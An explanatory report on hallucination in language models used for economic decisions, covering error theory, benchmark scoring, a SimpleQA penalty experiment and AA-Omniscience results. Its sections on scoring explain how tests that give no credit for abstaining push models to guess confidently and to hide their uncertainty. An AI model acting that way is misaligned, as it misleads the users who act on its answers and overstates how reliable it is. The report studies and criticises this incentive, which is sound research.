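# Hallucination, fluency and competence in language models used for economic decisions

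## Fluency, competence and hallucination in economic decisions

Language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn to predict text and then, after further training, answer questions and carry out tasks. Companies use them to draft strategy, compare suppliers and plan marketing, and private investors use them to read up on funds and shares. These uses involve economic decisions, which are choices about money or scarce resources, such as what to buy, what price to set or where to invest.

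Current models write clear, orderly, confident prose on almost any business question. The prose is just as good when it contains a factual error or ends in a bad recommendation, so the quality of the writing is a poor guide to whether a reader should act on it.

### How a language model produces text

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. The model receives a stretch of text from a large collection, mostly taken from the web, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and uses the error to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. After enough repetitions, the model can plausibly continue nearly any text.

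The training text does not label sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model sees only positive examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern. Grammar and spelling patterns recur in every document, so errors in them disappear with scale. A particular supplier's delivery record, however, may appear once or never. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that facts without repeated support in the training text lead to unavoidable errors at this stage of training.

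Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate the model's answers and the training shifts it towards the answers they prefer. To answer a question, the finished model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. It usually picks partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong.

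Many systems now also search the web, consult a company's files or work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This gives the model better material to work from. But the model still generates the answer one token at a time, and the answer reads equally well whether or not the material was good.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the language itself, including which strings can be words, how words combine into sentences, and which verb form goes with which subject. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on capacities that are not specific to language. The four they discuss are formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as it unfolds, and social reasoning.

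Language models acquired formal competence first. Mahowald and colleagues show how successive models continued the words "The meaning of life is". A neural network of the mid-2010s produced an ungrammatical jumble. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote grammatical sentences that did not quite make sense, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 wrote text that could pass for a person's. Formal competence also required less training text than many linguists had expected. One model, trained on about as many words as a child might hear, scored 86% on a test of distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, compared with 89% for people. Functional competence improved less evenly as models grew, and developers turned to specialised training and outside tools to improve it.

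A model can be fluent without being competent. For example, some models handled the grammar of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax is better, the semantics are too. A model with the same weakness could write a faultless sentence about price and demand and then misapply it.

The evidence for the distinction comes largely from the human brain. Brain areas that respond when people read or listen do not respond when they do arithmetic or follow a logical argument, and some people who have lost almost all language to a stroke can still play chess and solve sums. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that not all neuroscientists accept this reading of the evidence. They looked for a similar division inside five language models.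 For each of ten tasks, five formal and five functional, they isolated the circuit, meaning the smallest part of the model that can do the task when the rest is disabled. Formal and functional circuits shared few components, but the formal circuits also shared few with one another, so there was no single "language area". However, the formal circuits performed other formal tasks better than they performed functional ones. This is at most partial support for separate mechanisms, but the distinction is useful here mainly for describing performance, and that use does not depend on whether the mechanisms are separate.

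The text of Mahowald and colleagues' paper dates from April 2024, so its verdicts on particular models are out of date. Hanna and colleagues already noted that intensive further training had markedly improved reasoning. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025 on simulated procurement, scheduling and pricing, and the newer ones generally scored higher on all three. How far a model's judgement lags behind its prose should be measured anew for each model and each kind of task.

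### The terms

Fluency is how clear, well organised and confident a text sounds, whether or not it is true. Competence is the ability to do a particular kind of task well, judged by the results rather than the accompanying explanation. A model may therefore be competent at summarising contracts but poor at setting prices.

Reliability is how consistently a model gets a task right over repeated tries, rewordings and changed conditions. A model that picks the better supplier in nine runs out of ten looks competent on average, but a company that relies on the tenth run still buys from the wrong supplier. Consistency alone is not enough, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Fish and colleagues therefore report two scores. Their competency score measures how well a model pursues a single well-specified goal. Their reliability score uses the word more narrowly than the definition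 above, and measures how coherent a model's choices are when goals conflict.

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states confidently. Instead of hallucinating, a model can often abstain by declining to answer, asking for more information or passing the decision to a person. OpenAI gives figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
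|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

Ranked by right answers alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini. But someone who acted on every answer would have acted on nearly three times as many wrong answers with o4-mini. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got about 46% right and o4-mini about 24%.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it holds at 80% confidence are true. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If it assigns 50% confidence to a hundred claims and fifty are true, its calibration is perfect, but the user cannot tell which fifty are true. The user can tell from the 50% figure that the claims need checking before any money depends on them. A confident tone does not provide this information, because it can accompany a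 claim at any level of accuracy.

### Three ways for a memo to fail

Suppose a manufacturer needs a metal bracket to keep its assembly line running. A purchasing manager gives a language model the offers and delivery records of two suppliers, Northgate and Halden, and asks for a one-page memo with a recommendation. The model writes a memo with headings, a comparison and a firm conclusion in favour of Northgate.

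The model's text may contain a hallucination, such as a sentence that puts Northgate's on-time deliveries at 97% when that figure appears nowhere in the files. The figure is plausible, so the manager will find the error only by searching the files for its source.

The memo may also draw a wrong conclusion from correct figures. Northgate had 40 late deliveries in the first half of the year and 30 in the second, so the memo concludes that the firm is becoming more punctual. But Northgate made 1,000 deliveries in the first half and only 500 in the second, so the share of late ones rose from 4% to 6%. The manager can't find this error by checking the figures against the files and has to redo the reasoning.

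The choice can also contradict sound facts and analysis. In this version, the memo explains that a stopped line costs far more than any saving on price and shows that Halden is more punctual, but then recommends Northgate because its bracket is cheaper. The manager can catch this without any files by comparing the last paragraph with the earlier ones. If the model also places the order, the mismatch can be harder to see, because the memo recommends Halden while the order goes to Northgate.

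Researchers disagree on how much of this to call hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use the word broadly. Their survey covers statements that contradict a supplied document, additions the document does not support, and errors in logic, such as answering 50 to 5 + 5 × 5 (the correct answer is 30). In that sense, all three memos could count. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* instead singles out claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes between runs with identical instructions. It describes grouping these with systematic failures of reasoning, or with errors a model repeats consistently because its training data were wrong, as unhelpful.

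The narrower usage of "hallucination" is better for economic decisions because hallucinations and other errors need different remedies. Access to a database of delivery records may well prevent the invented 97%, but it doesn't help a manager whose memo contains a misreading of the records or a recommendation that disregards the memo's own reading of them. A company that measures only hallucinations could improve its score and keep buying from the wrong supplier.

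### Three uses

The harm a failure does depends on how the model is used. In the simplest use, the model supplies facts, such as a price or a summary of a contract, and a person does the reasoning and makes the choice. The main danger is then a false or missing fact. The person's judgement offers some protection, but little against a false number that is consistent with the other information.

A model can also act as an adviser, adding reasoning and a recommendation, so its memo can contain all three failures. A person still decides, so the result depends partly on whether that person checks the advice or trusts it because it is well written.

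A model acting as an agent uses tools over many steps, for example to place orders or set prices. In the simulations of Fish and colleagues, an agent has some tools that return information, such as past sales, and one that carries out an action, such as setting the current period's prices. It acts and receives the result in each of 100 periods, and no person reads a memo between steps. An early mistake can shape later ones, although the agent gets feedback that writing a single memo doesn't provide.

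Companies are interested in this last use. Fish and colleagues cite the head of the payments company Visa, who in 2025 described a plan for agents that buy on a customer's behalf, and a report that the bank JPMorgan Chase plans to use AI for shareholder voting decisions. In practice the uses overlap, because a model that summarises ten offers and leaves out the best one has already made part of the choice.

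### How widely people use models for these questions

The broadest regular measure of AI use by American firms is a U.S. Census Bureau survey. In the two weeks to 3 May 2026, 19.8% of all businesses and 33.9% of those in finance and insurance used AI in some business function (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Large firms use it more, and their use is growing. By early October, about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI, according to a six-round average that Willison calculated from the bureau's data (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

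*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports on a supplement to the survey that asked firms what they use AI for. Of the firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing and 45% in strategy and business development. Since about 18% of firms have adopted AI, roughly one American firm in twelve uses it for strategy. Sourcing, where the supplier memo would belong, was among the functions least likely to involve AI. The most common task for generative AI was writing or editing, at 85%, compared with 50% for searching for information. About 10% of the businesses approached for the supplement responded.

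Other surveys report much higher AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, though for only 1.5 hours a week on average. A 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey found that nearly nine in ten organisations use AI regularly. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that such figures describe different populations. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, while the Census Bureau's sample represents all employers, most of them small. The Census question also counts older techniques such as voice recognition as "AI", so none of these percentages measures how many firms use language models for decisions.

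Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a 2026 study by the polling company Gallup. Three quarters of American adults had sought financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those had used AI tools, or about one in seven of all adults. Only 3% of all adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. In a June 2026 survey by the polling company YouGov, 14% of 854 American investors without a current adviser used AI to learn about investment products or strategies, as did 25% of those under about 30.

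### What the different kinds of evidence can answer

These surveys only count users. Finding out whether those users made good decisions takes several other kinds of study.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why does training produce confident falsehoods at all? | How often they occur in a given business task |
| Tests of models | How often is a model right on tasks with a known answer? | Whether anyone would act on the errors |
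| Businesses run by models | What happens over a long series of linked decisions? | How typical a handful of runs is |
| Experiments on people | Does a model's advice change what people decide, and for the better? | How the same people act with their own money at stake |
| Documented cases | By what route did a false statement reach a real document or decision? | How common such cases are |
| Surveys | Who uses models, for what, and with how much confidence? | Whether the resulting decisions were sound |

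The tests of models need to be divided further, because a good result on one kind is little evidence of how a model would do on the others. Fish and colleagues distinguish benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that pose textbook questions in economics from those that have a model find facts in financial documents. Neither kind has the model run a business, as simulations do. In one simulation, VendingBench, a model operates a vending machine and its score depends on the profit. Nobody can calculate the highest profit available, so it is hard to tell a good result from a merely positive one. Fish and colleagues made their own pricing task simpler for this reason. They can calculate the best price in every period and measure how far the model fell short, but their market is much tidier than any real one.

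## Why language models state false facts with confidence

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered with a statistical term, DeepSeek with a group-buying scheme, and Claude with a closed-end investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. The researchers meant the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the three declined to answer or asked for context.

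Their paper, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 after a preprint in September 2025, gives two reasons for answers like these. Pretraining causes errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Developers then judge models by tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The paper supports the first claim with theorems. It supports the second with a short proof, a review of popular tests and an experiment, but not with direct evidence of how developers choose between models. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, which matters because they put much of the blame on tests that the whole industry shares.

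### From judging statements to writing them

The theory starts with what the researchers call the "Is-It-Valid" problem, in which a program has to classify a statement as valid or as an error. This looks easier than writing. Half of the statements come from the pretraining text, which the researchers assume has no errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. A program can learn to reject "Greatings" because spelling follows patterns, but it has no pattern to check a stranger's birthday against.

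Any language model can do this task without new training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. Write E for the set of plausible errors and |E| for how many there are. The rule is to accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and to reject it otherwise. (If a model produced nothing but errors, and each equally often, every error would have a probability of exactly 1/|E|.)

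The theorem connects two rates. The misclassification rate is the share of the half-and-half mixture that this rule gets wrong. The generation error rate is the share of the model's own output that is wrong. With V for the set of valid statements and δ for a measure of miscalibration, the theorem is:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

If the rule misjudges 15% of the mixture, the model's error rate is at least 30% minus the two corrections. If the rule does no better than a coin toss, it misjudges 50%, and nearly everything the model writes on that subject is wrong.

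The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mixture. The rule can make two kinds of mistake, one of which is to accept an error. The errors share half of the mixture equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The rule accepts a statement only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice that share. So every accepted error adds at least twice its share of the mixture to the generation error rate.

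The other mistake is to reject a valid statement. Suppose the valid statements that the rule rejects make up 20% of the pretraining text, and therefore 10% of the mixture. A calibrated model gives all rejected statements, valid or not, about the same total probability as the pretraining text does, so they make up about 20% of its output. At most |V| of them are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, which is very little. The rest of the 20% must be errors, which is again about twice the 10% of the mixture that the rule wrongly rejects.

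### What the proof assumes

The term δ is the difference between the share of the pretraining text that the rule accepts and the share of the model's own output that it accepts. A δ of zero is a weaker condition than calibration in the everyday sense, because it only requires two totals to match at a single cutoff. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the shares differed, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, so a training run that has settled should already have removed the difference.

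Without this condition the theorem would be false, because some models never make errors. Examples are a model that answers "I don't know" to everything and one that recites documents from an error-free collection. According to OpenAI's preprint of the paper, both fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the overall distribution of text.

The other assumptions matter to different degrees.

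- The pretraining text contains no errors. Real text contains many, so the researchers expect real error rates to be higher than the bound.
- Plausible errors far outnumber valid responses. This holds for birthdays (364 wrong dates for each person) and for revenue figures. For yes-or-no questions the correction |V|/|E| swallows the bound, and the paper has a separate theorem for multiple choice.
- Questions arrive with the same frequencies as in the training text. The researchers call this unrealistic and again expect more errors when it fails.
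- A response is either valid or an error. A market report with one false figure counts the same as a report with fifty, and a revenue figure that is 1% off counts the same as one that is ten times too high.

The last of these is the most awkward for economic use, where the size of an error often decides whether it matters.

### The rule for facts seen once

Applying the theorem requires an estimate of the misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues estimate it for what they call arbitrary facts, where no pattern lets a model work out one answer from the others. Questions about the annual revenue of private companies are an example, if we assume for now that the figures follow no such pattern.

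Some companies never appear in the training text. Training can't depend on a figure that the text doesn't contain, so Kalai and colleagues' proof treats such a company's figure as if it were drawn at random after training. Whatever the accept-or-reject rule does for that company, it will then be wrong half the time on average. The model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rule's, so nearly all the figures it gives for absent companies are wrong. Its overall error rate is therefore at least roughly the share of questions that concern absent companies.

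Nobody can count the absent companies directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share of all mentions. Suppose an analyst reads 1,000 randomly chosen mentions of private companies' revenue, and 300 of them concern a company that comes up only once. The chance that the next mention concerns a company the analyst hasn't seen is then about 300 in 1,000, or 30%. If many companies have turned up only once, many others probably haven't turned up at all.

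Together, these steps imply that if 30% of the revenue figures in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 30% of revenue questions wrong.

This rule uses the companies seen once to estimate how many companies the model has never seen. Those seen once are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong, because a model with a good memory could get all of them right. The 30% is a share of mentions, not of companies. If a text has 100 mentions, with 30 companies appearing once and seven appearing ten times each, the rate is 30% even though 81% of the companies appear only once.

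The full theorem subtracts three terms from the 30%. The first is δ, and the second is 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, which is about 0.2 percentage points if the model has to pick one of 1,000 revenue bands. The third allows for chance and is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. Because of this term, the guaranteed error rate is close to 30% only for very large collections of text. With 100 million examples the term is 1.5 points and the guarantee is about 28%. With a million it is nearly 12 points and the guarantee falls to 18%. With 10,000 the theorem guarantees nothing.

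Kalai and colleagues also prove a matching upper bound. A calibrated model that memorises every figure it has seen and guesses the rest at random errs at a rate of about 30% and hardly more. The rule therefore gives close to the best rate that a calibrated model can reach in this setting.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. The setting already allows for such answers, and a calibrated model learns to abstain as often as the text does. But the text's writers abstained when they lacked a figure, and the figures they lacked have little to do with the ones the model lacks.

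### Does the rule hold up?

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the rule in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen once. Repeating 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, halved hallucination in some cases but also made the model less calibrated, a trade-off consistent with the theorem. The simulations used small, artificial collections of facts, so they support the mechanism but don't give a hallucination rate for any commercial model.

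References to books and articles fit the rule less well. Authors advertise their work, so most titles appear many times, on personal pages, on publication servers and in other people's bibliographies. The rule therefore predicts few errors, yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues answer that the rule is only a lower bound and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is reasonable, but it means that a low share of facts seen once does not guarantee accuracy, even though a high share is a reason to expect errors.

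An earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, has no independent notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact in that framework is whatever the distribution of documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. The 2026 theory also counts true statements missing from the training text as valid, but it still treats everything in that text as true. If a company inflates its revenue in a press release and fifty websites copy it, a model that repeats the figure is correct under the theory, even though an investor would consider it wrong.

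Revenue figures aren't fully arbitrary either, because a company's headcount and industry narrow the range. A model could therefore give a decent estimate for a company that wasn't in its training data. But it still couldn't predict the exact figure, and if it states an estimate as if it came from the accounts, it has hallucinated.

### Why a guess beats an honest "I don't know"

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove false statements. The second part of the paper is about why so many survive.

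Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. A model that guesses strangers' birthdays will be right about once in 365 tries, and over thousands of questions it will rank above an otherwise identical model that abstains. The same scoring favours precise answers such as "30 September", because "some time in autumn" earns nothing even when it is true and is all that the model has grounds for.

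Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has another language model grade answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, while a fair one that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer containing a hallucination.

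Tests that record abstentions can still reward guessing. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues, who introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), wanted models to skip questions they weren't confident about, but developers often report only the share of correct answers. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a cleaned-up version of the test, and according to its *SimpleQA Verified*, the prompt tells models that "there's no penalty for being wrong". This is a fair way to measure how much models know, since they all get the same instruction, but it doesn't show whether a model would hold back when a wrong answer has consequences.

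It is harder to establish how much this scoring contributes to hallucination in finished products. The proof shows what a model would do if developers optimised it for these scores alone. Kalai and colleagues say developers do in effect optimise for them when they choose data, designs and finished models. This is plausible because companies advertise the scores prominently, but the paper doesn't compare models trained under different scoring rules.

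### When an answer is worth the risk

The remedy that the paper proposes is an old one from school exams. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, where L is the error penalty. If a model has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L), a threshold the researchers call t. The model should answer when p is above t and abstain when p is below it.

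| Error penalty L | Threshold t = L/(1 + L) | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Always answer |
| 1 | 50% | Answer if more likely right than wrong |
| 3 | 75% | Answer if wrong less than one time in four |
| 9 | 90% | Answer if wrong less than one time in ten |

A test can produce the same incentive without negative points by giving t points for an abstention and none for an error. If an abstention earns 0.75 points, a model gains by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

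Researchers have penalised language models for errors before, but usually after the test and without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the test to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model that knows the penalty should be able to decide when to guess, as a student can in an exam. The penalty can vary with the use, since a wrong acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. Setting L for a real business decision means estimating how much an error would lose relative to what a right answer would gain.

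### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, the researchers tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models then at or near the frontier: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (The notes that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They asked the questions first without a scoring rule and then with a stated rule at L = 0, 1, 3 and 9.

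They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers the question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the first answer is kept. Otherwise the result is "I don't know". This catches guesses that change from one try to the next, but not a false answer that the model repeats both times.

The table gives average scores per question. In each cell, the number before the arrow is for a single answer, and the number after it is for the consistency check.

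| Model | L = 0, rule unstated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule unstated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

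At L = 0 the score is accuracy, and in the first column the check lowers it for every model. A developer who looked only at that column would reject the check, even though it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%. With a stated rule, the check improves every score.

The improvement at L = 0 may be partly due to a change in method. Abstaining is pointless there, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers, which could be expected to raise accuracy. The results at L = 1 are better evidence because the method is the same with and without a stated rule.

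Stating the penalty helped even without a check, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 at L = 1. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, however, running the check without stating the penalty helped more than stating the penalty without the check. This suggests that, even with the penalty stated, these two models gave many answers they could have identified as doubtful.

This is clearer at the higher penalties. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero even when the rule was stated, unless they used the check. A program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. When the rule isn't stated, the answers don't depend on the penalty, so the scores at L = 3 and L = 9 can be calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

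| Model, rule unstated, no check | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | −0.5 | −2.3 |

These error rates are far higher than a user would see on ordinary questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that most questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included in the set. The researchers also used default settings and didn't try to compare companies fairly, so the table is a poor basis for choosing a supplier. It does show that models which give wrong answers this often on hard questions don't decline to answer often enough when the penalty for a wrong answer rises.

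A second comparison shows how much a stated scoring rule can change a ranking. In a new run without a stated rule, o4-mini again got more questions right, 20.6% against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer 63.2% of the questions. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and came out ahead, with 21.8% against 20.2%. The share of questions it declined fell by about 62 points while its accuracy rose by about 6, so only about one in ten of the added guesses was right. In the earlier run, it had got about 43% of the questions it chose to answer right. It had been declining the questions it was least able to answer, which lowered its accuracy score.

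### Errors of reasoning

The main theorem covers errors of reasoning as well as fact, because E can be any set of plausible errors. The researchers give the example of counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate tries. The model receives text as tokens such as "D" and "EEP" rather than as letters, which makes counting hard. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and got the right answer, one. In the theory, DeepSeek-V3's mistake is an error from a poor model rather than from missing information.

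A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both, though the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

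The theory is much less informative about business reasoning than about facts. It implies that a model which can't tell sound calculations from unsound ones will write unsound ones, but it has no measure comparable to the count of facts seen once in training for predicting how often. In the purchasing memo that overlooked the drop in Northgate's total deliveries, the correct reasoning follows a general pattern that a better model can learn, so the theory sets no lower limit on the rate of such errors. Some problems, such as decrypting a message without the key, are hard for any computer, and a model can only abstain or guess.

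The theory also doesn't cover choices between options. It treats responses as valid or invalid, but a recommendation to buy from the more expensive supplier may be neither until somebody specifies what the company wants. The theory doesn't cover misunderstandings caused by missing details in the user's question either. OpenAI's preprint gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones.

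### What search and further training change

Search reduces errors about facts that appeared only once in training, because a model that can read a company's filed accounts doesn't need to have memorised them. OpenAI reports that some models score nearly 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA. But many private companies publish no revenue figure, so a search for one finds nothing. If developers select models for accuracy alone, a model still benefits from guessing in these cases. Search also doesn't stop a model from finding the right documents and miscalculating from them.

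Further training can remove errors that the pretraining text taught, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It also changes calibration. OpenAI's preprint reproduces results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. A user loses useful information if the model's probabilities no longer match how often it is right. The change could in principle be a good sign, though, since the theorem implies that a model without errors can't be calibrated in the sense of a small δ.

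Training a model on a company's own documents may also make it hallucinate more. The preprint cites a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, who found that training on new information can lower hallucination at first and then raise it.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Many writers have concluded that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's preprint lists several examples, including a 2024 *Scientific American* article titled "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". One could take the theorems above as support, since they set a minimum error rate that no amount of clean data removes.

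Kalai and his colleagues reject that reading because the floor applies to calibrated pretrained models, and a finished product doesn't have to stay calibrated. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and calculations such as "3 + 8". It responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. OpenAI adds that abstaining doesn't require a large model. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

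The counterexample settles the literal question, but the program is useless for most work. The preprint also cites theoretical results showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The disagreement is therefore largely about what the model is required to do. A system that must answer every question will sometimes be wrong, because it cannot find the answers to some questions. Allowing it to decline can prevent these errors if it can tell which questions to decline. The four models did this badly, as their negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9 show.

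Newer models are much better at declining to answer when they don't know. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, and its hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. The lowest rate on an earlier 2026 leaderboard was 17%. By late 2026, the company's *All evaluations* showed two versions of Gemini 4 at 4%, but the test had been revised, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, which fits OpenAI's point about size. A model can have a low rate and still know little, since one that declined every question would score 0%. The most accurate model on the same leaderboard was Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% of its answers right.

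## Tests of factual accuracy on financial questions

A model may give a wrong revenue figure because it misremembered the figure, misread the annual report that the user supplied, miscalculated from correct inputs, or made up a number that the report never gave. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), both of the Canadian bank CIBC, argue that the remedy should depend on the cause. If a model gives an outdated interest rate, for example, letting it look up the current one is a better fix than retraining it. Most tests isolate one or two of these causes.

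### Answers from memory

AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test on which two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, tests models on memory alone, without documents or a search tool. Its first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, law, health and engineering. A program wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and the researchers used leading models to check that the questions were hard enough. Models are instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

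Another language model then grades the answers. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the number of answers in these four groups, the three main scores are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

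hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index is the scoring rule from the previous section with an error penalty of 1.

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so a model can lead on accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate if it guesses at most of the questions it can't answer. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%.

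Despite Haiku's low rate, its answers were no more trustworthy than GPT-5's. Per hundred questions, GPT-5 gave 39 right answers and about 49 wrong ones, while Haiku gave 16 right and about 22 wrong. Leaving partially correct answers aside, 44% of GPT-5's answers and 42% of Haiku's were right. Haiku's advantage was that it left far more questions unanswered, so the user or a search tool could look them up.

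At the time, only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index, so a program that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on both the index, with a score of 67, and accuracy, with 79%. The 12-point difference means that the model answered 12% of the questions wrongly. It didn't get 21% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate was about 57% (the published figures are rounded, so it could be from 51% to 63%).

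GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on accuracy. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), its hallucination rate is 59% at the highest effort setting, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol's is 55%. So the two most accurate models give a wrong answer to more than half of the questions they can't get right, compared with 4% for the two Gemini 4 versions.

Models probably didn't get these scores by memorising the test. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the index averaged 0.2 points lower on the public ones. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

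### One performance, three error rates

The wrong answers of Claude Fable 5.2 produce very different percentages depending on what they are a share of.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| All questions | 12% |
| Questions it answered, leaving out partially correct answers | 13% |
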